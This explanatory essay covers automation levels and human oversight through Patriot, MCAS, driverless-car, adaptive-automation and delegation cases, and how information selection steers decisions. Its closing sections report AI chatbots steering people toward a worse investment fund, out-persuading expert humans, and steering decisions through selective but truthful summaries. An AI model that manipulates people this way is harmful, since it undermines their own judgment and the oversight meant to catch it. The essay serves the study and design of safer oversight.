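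Information handling was highly automated in both cases. Decision selection was at about level 5 on the ten-level scale for the Tornado and at level 7 or above for the F/A-18. The four-stage model would allow automatic fire at a ballistic missile seconds away, but not at an aircraft when there is time to check. However, the software's classification of the target determined which rule applied, so an error in information analysis also removed the limit on decision automation. The crew had no separate way to know that it should have more time.

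The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly and that Patriot batteries had too little information about the wider air traffic. It also found that the Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It recommended more human involvement and control. The identification problem was old, and Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as "puzzled as to why this deficiency never garners enough resolve" for a proper fix.

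Twelve years of training that concentrated on ballistic missiles had also weakened the skills crews needed to keep track of all aircraft, the Army admitted in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

The board nevertheless called the Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, Patriots appear to have shot down nine missiles. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the software had many chances to make a mistake. If it mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would make about four such mistakes alongside the nine correct identifications, and nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screen would be friendly aircraft. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle,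 formerly the Pentagon's head of weapons testing, pointed out that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British. A rule against firing at aircraft without outside confirmation would have used that knowledge, but it could not have helped a crew that believed it was looking at a missile.

### One sensor and an assumed backup

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the airliner handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) compensated by tilting the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. It acted without the pilots' approval and could act again seconds after they had corrected it. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight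 in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and respond with an existing procedure, which includes switching off the motor that moves it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, but had not reproduced the sensor fault that would cause the movement. On the accident flights, that fault also set off alerts about speed and altitude and a stall warning that shook the control column. The Lion Air pilots had to work out the cause without knowing that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual.

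MCAS acquired information, analysed it and acted automatically. Its decision selection was at about level 8, since it gave the pilots no message that it was acting. The four-stage model should have ruled out this design. A single unchecked sensor isn't reliable enough for a high level of information automation, and the limit on high-risk decisions would have allowed MCAS only to suggest an action. The exception for decisions that leave people too little time to respond did not apply, because pilots have always lowered the nose themselves.

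But the model depends on the designers' estimate of risk. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", assuming that pilots would deal with it. A team that entered that rating into the four-stage procedure might well have judged the decision fairly low in risk and allowed the same design. MCAS could also do more harm by acting wrongly than by failing to act, the opposite of Auto GCAS. If it failed to act, the aircraft would handle somewhat differently, but if it acted wrongly and repeatedly, it could crash the aircraft.

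In 2020 the FAA let the aircraft fly again after Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors, act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never push harder than pilots can counter with the control column. MCAS still acts without approval, so its position on the ten-level scale hardly changed. Boeing made the system safer by checking its information and limiting its action, which a designer who looked only at the level of decision automation would have missed.

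### Cars with and without a driver to fall back on

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels. At level 0 the person drives. At level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. A level 3 car watches the road itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over on request. A level 4 car needs no driver within its permitted conditions and must bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. A level 5 car isn't limited to certain conditions. These levels mainly describe who watches the road and who takes over, so they don't correspond to levels on the ten-level scale.

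Level 2 systems leave the driver with little to do but require them to be ready to take over all of the driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants that compared Level 2 systems with manual driving, and found no overall difference in mental workload. Drivers using the automation looked away from the road more, by about half a standard deviation, both on real roads and in simulators.

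The evidence on phones and other distractions is weaker. Drivers did more of these side tasks with the automation on (0.28 standard deviations), but nearly all of the difference came from three groups in simulators. On real roads the difference was 0.11, which could easily be chance. Vasta and Biondi also found signs that small studies finding little effect on side tasks had gone unpublished, but no such signs for studies of where drivers looked. In two of the studies, drivers who already knew the technology did more side tasks while using it, as one would expect if complacency grows with experience.

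In their review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) found that drivers of cars that do not need constant watching completed 261% as many tasks on a screen as manual drivers. Drivers using cruise control that only kept a distance from the car in front completed 112% as many. Drivers in both kinds of car could be more aware of their surroundings than manual drivers if experimenters told them to look for objects, and less aware if they did something else. So automation gives drivers spare attention, but designers can't count on them to use it to watch the road.

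On a strict reading, the four-stage model would rule out level 2, because the car makes risky decisions and a person may have to take over. But the model offers no workable replacement, since a car can't suggest each small turn of the wheel and wait for an answer. Designers can limit the car to warnings, which are information automation, or build one that never relies on a driver to take over. The second option fits the model only if the car can handle unforeseen faults.

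Waymo has taken that second route with its driverless taxis. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared crashes that the company had to report to the federal government with estimates for human drivers on similar roads in the same places. The taxis had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, with a margin of error from 87% to 99%, and the team found no type of crash in which they did significantly worse. In an earlier paper covering 7.1 million miles, the team put the taxis' rate of police-reported crashes at 2.1 per million miles, less than half the human rate.

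This is good evidence that removing the driver can be safer than ordinary human driving in places like these. The comparison does not include level 2 cars or unusually careful drivers, and the company was studying its own product and made many small choices about the benchmark that could have affected the result. The comparison is also weak evidence about unforeseen faults, such as a car making a harmful safety manoeuvre because it has misjudged a collision. In October 2023 a taxi from a rival company, Cruise, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, misjudged the type of collision, and pulled over to the kerb as designed, dragging her about 20 feet.

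### What the records can show

The table sets out the cases, with approximate positions on the ten-level scale.

| System | Acquisition and analysis | Decision | Action | Would the four-stage model allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown | Automatic, several sensors | 7 | Automatic, runs to completion | Yes, no time for a person |
| Auto GCAS | Automatic, navigation data and stored map | 7, with override | Automatic | Yes, no time for a person |
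| Patriot, 2003 | Automatic, including classification | 5, or 7 and above in automatic mode | Automatic after launch | Against missiles yes, against aircraft no |
| MCAS, as first sold | Automatic, one sensor | About 8 | Automatic and repeated | No, if designers had rated the risk correctly |
| Level 2 car | Automatic, with the driver also watching | 7, with override | Automatic | No, a driver must be ready to take over |
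| Driverless taxi | Automatic | 10 while driving | Automatic | Only if it can handle unforeseen faults |

Unlike accident files, Waymo's record includes the miles driven without a crash. But 56.7 million miles is too few to show much about fatal crashes. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles. A fleet that averaged one fatal crash per 100 million miles would have a 57% chance of driving 56.7 million without one. A fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower than that. Similarly, the 737 MAX flew passengers for 17 months before its first crash.

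A machine's record can look better than it is when people make up for its failures. When the automatic shutdown first failed at Salem, an operator shut the reactor down at almost the same moment, so staff didn't notice the failure until they investigated the second one. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same fault set off MCAS on the same aircraft, but a third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped the crew switch off the motor, and they landed safely. Accident files leave out rescues like this one, which was the best warning anyone had. After Salem, the NRC required plants to show that they analysed every unscheduled shutdown before restarting.

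Good records can also go out of date or fail to transfer. Waymo changes its software and adds cities, so some of its miles were driven by older software on other streets. A software fault is also present in every car that runs the software, unlike one human driver's mistake. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses.

Records seldom show which level of automation is best, because most systems run at only one. No country, for example, operates a comparable set of reactors without automatic shutdown. Owners of Level 2 cars drive both with and without the automation, but they tend to use it on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile anyway. Comparing the two sets of miles directly would therefore make the automation look safer than it is.

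## Experiments in which authority shifts during the work

Auto GCAS leaves a fighter to its pilot until a crash is seconds away, flies the recovery and hands the aircraft back. Most automatic systems stay at one level of automation. Since at least the 1980s, researchers have proposed changing the level during the work, so that people get help when they are overloaded and do the task themselves the rest of the time. They call automation adaptive if the system can make the change and adaptable if the person makes it. If this works, designers could get much of the benefit of a high level in routine work while keeping people involved enough to cope with a failure.

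### What starts a shift and what ends it

Inagaki (2001), in *Adaptive Automation*, distinguished sharing control from trading it. An anaesthetist and a pump share control if she sets the dose and the pump continuously adjusts it. They trade control if the pump takes over dosing while she clears the patient's airway and she resumes dosing afterwards.

Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, sorted the triggers for a shift into five classes: the operator, the system, the environment, the task, and time or place. The pump might take over because the anaesthetist asks it to, her heart rhythm suggests she is overloaded, the operation has reached a busy phase, or ten minutes have passed.

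Each kind of trigger has a weakness. Event triggers work only for events that designers foresaw, and they don't account for how well the person is coping. Triggers based on the person's errors do, but only after the work has started to go wrong. Sensors can read brain signals continuously, even when someone is thinking hard without pressing anything, but engineers have to tune the software to each individual.

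Designers also have to decide who may order the shift. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, had 40 novices do a simulated air traffic control task in which the computer either imposed each shift or suggested it. During the automated periods, people did better when the computer had suggested the shift. Clamann expected answering suggestions to hurt performance when the automation supported analysis or decisions, but found no sign of this.

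Returning control needs its own rule. If a pump takes over when the anaesthetist's workload score passes 70 and withdraws as soon as the score drops below 70, control could pass back and forth every few seconds. Designers can avoid this by setting a lower threshold for withdrawing or a minimum time before the pump withdraws. Feigh and colleagues noted that researchers had paid much less attention to ending a shift in authority than to starting one, although autopilots that disengaged unexpectedly had caused accidents.

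### Which stages gained

*Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) tested adaptive automation at each of the four stages. It was a NASA report, with a journal version in 2005. Forty students, in five groups of eight, had to clear simulated aircraft for landing before the aircraft reached the airport or collided. They saw the radar screen through a small window that they had to move around, and each clearance took two clicks and about 30 seconds.

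Four groups each got software help with a different stage. For acquisition, the software moved the window and could lock on to aircraft. For analysis, it displayed a table of every aircraft's speed, direction and risk of collision. For decisions, it ranked the aircraft by priority. For action, it issued the clearance after the first click. The fifth group always worked by hand.

All the students also had to keep a gauge within its normal range, a task that measured how much attention they had to spare. When a student's score on this task fell one standard deviation below their training average, an experimenter switched the help on without warning. When the score rose to one standard deviation above that average, the experimenter switched the help off, again without warning.

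Help with action produced the clearest gains. In the second of two 20-minute trials, students who sometimes had help with action cleared more aircraft than the always-manual group, even during the minutes when both worked by hand. They also seemed to do best while the help was on, but that comparison of stages was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). Students who had help with acquisition or action had better gauge scores than those who had help with analysis. Help with decisions produced no clear gain over the other kinds.

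Students did worse on the gauge when the analysis aid's table was on the screen, probably because they spent time studying it. The switching rule was based on the assumption that the aid would free attention, so it removed the table only when a student scored well above average on the gauge, which the table made harder. A pump that displayed more readings when an anaesthetist was overloaded, and removed them only once she seemed relaxed, would have the same flaw.

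The gain for action is less certain than it looks. The action and acquisition groups had five aircraft on the screen at a time, and the analysis and decision groups had six. The researchers chose these numbers to even out the workload, but they scored students on the percentage of aircraft cleared, and a high percentage may have been easier to reach with fewer aircraft. No group had help throughout, so the experiment did not test whether switching it on and off was better than leaving it on.

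In a 1997 experiment by Hilburn and others, which Kaber and colleagues describe, experienced air traffic controllers handled simulated arrivals with a decision aid that was always on, always off, or on only in heavy traffic. Mental workload increased least when the aid was on only in heavy traffic. This result gives some support to adaptive decision automation among professionals, though lower workload does not show that they would have coped better with a failure.

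### Supervising several vehicles

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser also compared fixed and adaptive help in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (2009). Sixteen young adults each flew 12 simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets seen from a drone, rerouted a ground vehicle around obstacles, answered radio messages and pressed a key whenever a unit changed position on a map.

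Participants had no aid in some missions. In others, software took over target identification halfway through. In the adaptive missions, it did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than two of the first four map changes. The table gives results for the second half of the missions, except for workload, which participants rated for each whole mission.

| Measure | No aid | Fixed aid | Adaptive aid |
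|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both aids were clearly better than no aid. Participants also noticed more map changes and reported less workload with the adaptive aid than with the fixed one, but the difference in their answers about the situation could be due to chance. Parasuraman and colleagues report the improvement in noticing changes as 54% in one place and 34% in another. It is about 35% when calculated from the percentages in the table.

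But the two aids were almost the same. The 16 participants flew 64 adaptive missions between them, and in 60 they did poorly enough to trigger the aid, which came on at the midpoint, exactly as the fixed aid did. Even if participants had noticed every change in the other four missions and matched their fixed-aid average in the 60, the adaptive average would be about 46%, well below the reported 58%. Most of the advantage must therefore come from chance or from some unreported difference between the conditions. The experiment is good evidence for automatic target recognition but very weak evidence for giving it only to people who need it.

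### Brain signals and buttons

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, ran two experiments with 40 students each and analysed data from 36 in each. The students watched gauges for faults, balanced fuel between tanks and kept a moving circle on a target. Only this last task, tracking, switched between manual and automatic.

In the first experiment, electrodes on the scalp recorded students' brain activity. Every two seconds, software updated an index of engagement by dividing the strength of the faster brain rhythms by that of the slower ones. To keep engagement steady, the software gave students the tracking task when their index fell and took it away when the index rose. In the second experiment, students pressed a key to get ten seconds of automatic tracking. Each experiment had a control group in which the task switched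 on another student's schedule, so members' own brain activity or key presses had no effect on the switching.

Students whose brain signals controlled the switching afterwards rated their workload at 58.6 on average, compared with 73.5 for those who used the key. Bailey and colleagues concluded that the brain-based system reduced workload by 20.3%, the only significant difference between the two systems. The two groups took part in separate experiments, so other differences between them could have contributed.

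The control groups' results suggest instead that having to work the key added workload. These groups averaged 63.3 in the first experiment and 60.5 in the second, close to the brain-triggered group. Students who got somebody else's switches found the work about as easy as those whose switches were matched to their own brain activity, so reading brain signals helped little. Working the key also seems to have distracted students from the fuel tanks, which they managed worse than their control group did.

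This is evidence against that key more than against letting people decide. Someone who wanted a minute of help had to press it six times, and most students used automation only about 7% of the time. Bailey and colleagues acknowledged that a longer period of automation, or one the user chose, might have worked better.

One result does favour the brain signals. In the first experiment, students who had scored high on a questionnaire measuring how readily they trust automation knew less about the state of the other instruments if they received a switching schedule taken from someone else, but not if their own brain signals controlled the switching. Brain-based switching may therefore help people prone to complacency, though each such subgroup had only about nine students.

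### Who should abort a take-off

When an engine fails during take-off, the crew must quickly decide whether to stop or continue. Below a certain speed the aircraft can still stop on the runway. If an aircraft gaining four knots a second loses an engine eight knots below that speed, the pilot has two seconds to begin stopping. If she takes three, the aircraft may run off the end. If the engine fails 40 knots below that speed, she has ten seconds and can check whether the warning is real.

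Toshiyuki Inagaki of the University of Tsukuba in Japan used probabilities to compare the risks of leaving this decision to the pilot and of automating it. Inagaki found that neither the pilot nor the automation should always decide, and that authority should pass between them depending on the situation. In a related analysis of emergencies, Inagaki concluded that the machine should have control when a person cannot respond effectively in the time available.

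The four-stage model makes a similar exception for time, but designers apply it once, when they set the level, whereas Inagaki's approach applies it to each engine failure. Designers would no longer have to choose between automating every abort and automating none, but the analysis would still depend on accurate estimates of how long pilots take to respond and how often engine warnings are false.

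In *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, Inagaki (1995) concluded that it was unwise to keep a person in control in every case, a principle that many designers of aircraft automation accept. Inagaki analysed a person supervising a complex process with a computerised warning system, using a model that allowed for people who distrust the warnings or misunderstand the situation.

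Designers can give a pilot better information while leaving her in charge. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) reports an experiment in which a display showing "Go" or "Abort" after an engine failure was more effective than a conventional one. This fits the icing researchers' view that a recommendation may be better than a description when a pilot must act at once.

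### Delegating as to a subordinate

A button that automates one task for ten seconds is a crude form of adaptable automation. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) models automation on how supervisors give work to subordinates. A manager might ask an assistant to get her to Los Angeles by Monday, or might specify the booking website, a direct flight, a car and a hotel. The first request leaves the assistant more decisions. The assistant also has more authority if the manager doesn't need to approve each booking, or if the assistant can spend $5,000 instead of $100. A machine's level of automation can be raised in the same three ways.

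Miller proposed seven levels of authority.

| Authority | What the subordinate may do |
|---|---|
| Full | Plan and act without reporting |
| Inform | Plan and act, then report |
| Override | Act unless the supervisor steps in |
| Approval | Plan, but act only after the supervisor agrees |
| Recommend | Suggest a plan, which the supervisor may use or ignore |
| Monitor | Watch the supervisor's own work and offer criticism |
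| None | Nothing |

At the "monitor" level, the machine checks the person but can't stop her, which partly fills a gap in the ten-level scale. The person can also set a different level for each part of a job. In Miller's example, a drone has to photograph a target. The automation needs approval to launch the drone, has full authority to fly it to the target, and can only make recommendations about the photograph. Limits on resources work the same way, so the automation might use its own company's drone freely but need permission to use the battalion's. Policy can set limits in advance, such as a rule that a person must approve every weapon release.

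*Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) describes an interface that works like a sports team's playbook. The person calls a "play", meaning a goal with an agreed set of ways to reach it, and can add instructions or leave the details to the machine. This approach divides work more finely than the four stages, which Miller regarded as coarse groupings of tasks, and lets the person change the division during the job. Miller and Parasuraman built a prototype for planning drone missions.

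Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision*, tested a simple version in three experiments. People supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against a team of equal size. They could call plays, steer the robots from point to point, or do both. The results gave the approach some initial support, but losing the game had no serious consequences, so the results provide little evidence about how people would delegate when mistakes are dangerous.

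Feigh and colleagues objected that delegating takes time and attention, which people may lack when they most need help. A playbook reduces this demand because one call can replace many instructions. An anaesthetist could also set the pump's authority before the operation, while she has time to think, for example by allowing it to make small adjustments whenever she is working on the airway.

### Pooling 35 studies

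*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 experiments and quasi-experiments that compared adaptive or adaptable automation with fixed automation or manual work. The results are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean that changing the level of automation did better.

| Outcome | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | about 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Lower workload | about 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
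| Safety | about 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

Ratings in Bailey and colleagues' experiments had a standard deviation of about 15 points, so a workload effect of 0.50 standard deviations would equal seven or eight points on their scale. The safety studies rarely measured accidents and used substitutes such as situation awareness and people's responses when automation failed.

These figures need more caution than the intervals suggest. All three intervals extend exactly 0.25 either side of the average, which would be an odd coincidence if different numbers of studies measured each outcome. Johnson promised statistics on how much the studies disagreed but did not report them. Johnson also did not list the 35 studies, and the discussion of workload relies on two papers that are missing from the references, so another researcher could not repeat the calculation.

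Combining comparisons against manual work with comparisons against fixed automation is an even bigger problem. In the drone experiment, the fixed aid alone nearly doubled the share of map changes people noticed. If many of the 35 studies compared adaptive help with no help, the averages would mostly measure the benefit of automation, and the benefit of switching authority during the work could be much smaller.

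Johnson reported the strongest gains when the person's measured state triggered the change, weaker gains when events did, and the weakest and least consistent gains when performance did. Johnson gave no separate figures for the three triggers. Earlier experiments by Sauer and others, which Johnson cites, suggest why performance triggers might do badly. People whose errors triggered the switch sometimes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than people who controlled the switch themselves. A clerk might feel the same strain if software took over her invoices each time she made a mistake.

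There is even less evidence on skills, though preserving them is a main reason for giving work back to people. None of the 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Only two tested how people worked by hand afterwards. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline.

### The person's state and the machine's record

The adaptive systems in these experiments take on more authority because a person is busy, disengaged or making mistakes, or because there is no time for a person to act. Feigh and colleagues do not list the machine's past accuracy as a trigger. The nearest example they give is a naval system, described by Arciszewski and others, that hands a target to a person when the software has trouble identifying it. That system responds to difficulty with the current target and doesn't gain authority from past successes.

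When people talk of an AI system earning trust, they mean a different kind of shift. After a year of correct recommendations, a company might let its system pay invoices without asking, then withdraw that permission after a serious error. Utah is piloting this approach with an AI prescriber, which doctors check less closely as it handles more patients. Such changes take months and depend on a count of the system's correct and incorrect decisions, whereas an adaptive system can shift authority within minutes based only on evidence about the person.

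A person's state is a poor guide to when a machine should take over unless there is also a record of the machine's errors. Suppose an invoice system gets 1% of invoices wrong, each uncaught error costs 10,000, and a clerk's check costs 20. A clerk who catches only 20% of the errors then just breaks even with letting the system pay without asking. If she is that overloaded at the end of the quarter, when the invoices are also unusual and the system gets 3% of them wrong, the cost per invoice is 260 with her check (0.03 × 0.8 × 10,000 + 20) and 300 without it. Taking the work away from her because she is overloaded would raise the cost.

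Designers can combine the two kinds of shift by letting the record set the highest level allowed and the person's state move the level below it. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is under 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 invoices in a row without an error, drawn from the kind of work the system will do. Until then, an overloaded clerk could get help sorting invoices, or the payments could wait until she has time, but the system would not make payments by itself.

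The two kinds of shift can also interfere with each other. If a system acts alone only when the clerk is busy, she will check it mostly on quiet days, and her record of its errors will come mostly from easier invoices. The company could correct for this by having someone later review a random sample of the payments the system made alone during busy periods.

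## How selecting and framing information steers a decision

The four-stage model allows a high level of information automation because a person still makes the decision. But an anaesthetist chooses a treatment based on what she has seen, so the monitor's designer has some influence over that choice, even if the monitor never proposes a treatment.

### Highlighting and filtering

Suppose an anaesthetist's monitor takes 12 readings. One design displays all 12 and shows the three it ranks most urgent in red, which is called highlighting, or cueing. Another displays only those three, which is called filtering. If the software wrongly ranks the most important reading fourth, the anaesthetist can still find it on the first display by looking. With the second, she has to suspect that something is missing and ask for it.

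Highlighting therefore looks much safer, but it can also make people miss things. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, had 16 people, half of them from the military, search pictures of hilly terrain in a virtual-reality room for hidden tanks, soldiers and land mines. For half the targets, an arrow pointed the way and turned into a frame around the target once it came into view. Some scenes also contained a nuclear device, and the experimenters had told everyone that reporting it took priority over the ordinary targets.

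The arrows helped people find the targets they expected but drew attention away from the nuclear device, even though nothing hid the device and the arrow pointed at a real target. Yeh and colleagues called this cognitive tunnelling. It was weaker when the frame appeared on the target itself, as if part of the landscape, than when the symbols stayed in the middle of the display. Yeh (2000) found the same tunnelling in later experiments for a doctoral thesis, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, and reported that it depended on how reliable the cues were.

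Experiments with augmented-reality headsets have found that cues speed up search overall, but that people often follow them even when they are wrong. Keeping the raw data on the screen protects a person only if she has the time and a reason to look at it.

Filtering also hides the machine's misses from the people meant to judge it. Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices, ten of them false, and its software passes 50 to a clerk, including nine of the false ones. The clerk soon learns that 41 of the 50 were false alarms, but she never sees the tenth false invoice. After a year the company would know the software's false alarm rate well but have little idea of its miss rate, and it might conclude that the software was overcautious. If the software highlighted the 50 but still showed her all 1,000, she might come across the tenth by accident.

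The company could check a random sample of the hidden invoices, but a sample of 100 from the 950 would have only about a one in ten chance of including the false one.

### The first route on the screen

Layton, Smith and McCoy studied what happens when a machine makes a suggestion before people have thought about the problem. The suggestion is decision automation, but much of its effect came from changing what people looked at.

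Airline pilots often have to change route in flight to avoid a storm, weighing fuel and time against a forecast that may be wrong. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 of them planning software with the same weather maps. Ten could only draw routes, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time for each. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits on turbulence and rain that they set themselves. The last ten had both of these tools, but the computer also displayed a route as soon as the flight came up, using a default limit of no turbulence and no rain.

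Each pilot worked through the same four flights. The table omits the fourth, on which the three groups' choices did not differ clearly.

| Software | First flight: chose the computer's route | Second flight: chose the more efficient northern side | Third flight: chose the computer's poor eastern route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot draws routes | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Computer suggests on request | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
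| Computer suggests at once | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

On the second flight the computer's help was useful. There were headwinds south of the storm, and three of the pilots who drew their own routes never looked at the wind map. The southern routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer.

On the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer's default suggestion was poor. The software treated the weather forecast as certain, so it routed the aircraft between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. Layton and colleagues emphasise that 40% of the pilots who were automatically given this suggestion accepted it. But each group had only ten pilots, so the difference between four pilots choosing this route and one in the comparison group could easily be chance (an exact test gives p = 0.30). The first flight is better evidence that suggestions change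 choices, because the difference between groups was much larger, but all the routes pilots chose on it were reasonable.

The pilots' comments as they worked help to explain the difference. Those who drew a route had to choose it one leg at a time. When deciding whether to turn towards the destination, they zoomed in and saw how close the next leg passed to the forecast storm. Several then asked what would happen if the storm moved further north. Most pilots who had a suggested route looked at it on the map of the whole country, where the line was clear of the storm, and accepted it without asking that question, although they had access to the same data.

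On the third flight, nine of the ten pilots who received an automatic suggestion worked out alternatives in a different direction, compared with five of the ten who drew their own routes. The pilots with suggestions were therefore not trusting the computer blindly. But several of them rejected the western route because it had moderate turbulence in its last third, then fell back on the computer's route, which had become the default, without examining its risks as closely. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

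The designers' default limits also determined which route ten pilots saw first. When a pilot told the same software to accept light turbulence and light rain, it suggested the western route. Layton and colleagues had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertainty, but admitted that they had not foreseen this on the first flight. Designers who try to predict such effects from general principles may also miss them.

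### A truthful investigation that doubles convictions

The pilots made mistakes that a more careful planner might have avoided. But Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that selected information can steer even someone who reasons perfectly and knows how it was selected.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers the two mistakes equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. At exactly 50% she has no preference, and they assume that she convicts. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. He must report the result truthfully and in full, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

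If the prosecutor does not investigate, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. His best choice is an investigation that flags all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent.

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the investigation flags all 30. It also flags 30 of the 70 innocent defendants and clears the other 40. By Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a flagged defendant is guilty with probability 30 ÷ (30 + 30), or 50%, so the judge convicts all 60. The table compares this investigation with others that the prosecutor could have chosen, all of which flag every guilty defendant.

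| Innocent defendants flagged | Probability that a flagged defendant is guilty | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30 | 100 |
| 1 in 7 | 75% | 40 | 90 |
| 3 in 7 | 50% | 60 | 70 |
| 4 in 7 | 43% | 0 | 70 |
| All | 30% | 0 | 70 |

When the prosecutor flags three in seven innocent defendants, the judge gets 70 verdicts right, the same number she would get by acquitting everyone without any evidence. The investigation doesn't make her more accurate, but it helps the prosecutor a great deal. Her reasoning is sound, since she cannot do better with the evidence she has. He gains by flagging innocent defendants along with guilty ones until the flag is only just convincing. If he flags four in seven, she stops believing the flag and he gets no convictions.

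The prosecutor has no authority over the verdict, so he would not appear on the ten-level scale. In the four-stage model, he controls information acquisition and analysis, and the judge makes every decision.

The example makes the strong assumptions that the prosecutor knows exactly how much evidence the judge needs and cannot change the investigation after seeing where it leads. Designers of a real summary or alert seldom know their readers that well, which makes steering harder. Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal the result. Software that summarises a file can leave things out, and its readers may not know how it selects what to include, which makes steering easier.

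The judge's standard of proof also limits the prosecutor. The highest conviction rate he can reach is the share of guilty defendants divided by the probability of guilt the judge requires, or 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60%. If she requires 90%, because she thinks convicting an innocent person is far worse than freeing a guilty one, he can reach only about 33%. A company that demands strong evidence before making a risky payment is likewise harder to steer into paying, but easier to steer into withholding payments it owes.

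An AI system can produce the same pattern without a prosecutor's motives. Its developer may have trained it in a way that happens to favour one outcome, or set the sensitivity of an alert to suit another customer. An auditor would have to compare cases whose facts differ in an important way and check whether the system's summaries differ too. Checking whether each sentence is true would not reveal the problem.

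### How far AI systems move people

In 2026 several research groups measured how much AI systems change what people choose or believe. Most studied conversations, in which the AI can respond to objections.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of them unambiguously better. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of participants choosing it rose by over 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by almost 30 points. Because one fund was objectively worse, this fall measures harm and not just a change of taste. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome. Human advisers paid to promote a fund also influenced choices, but significantly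 less.

Written text can change people's views without any conversation. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. The messages moved their views by almost 10 points. Labelling a message as written by an AI or by a human expert made no difference, although most participants believed the label. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the situation of an office worker reading a draft that an AI has prepared.

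These effects probably arise in part because AI systems can supply so much evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and found AI systems reliably more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI was also nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations for a children's charity. Experts who had practised against the AI could match it when it was limited to human speed and message lengths, so its advantage seems to have come from giving people more information more quickly.

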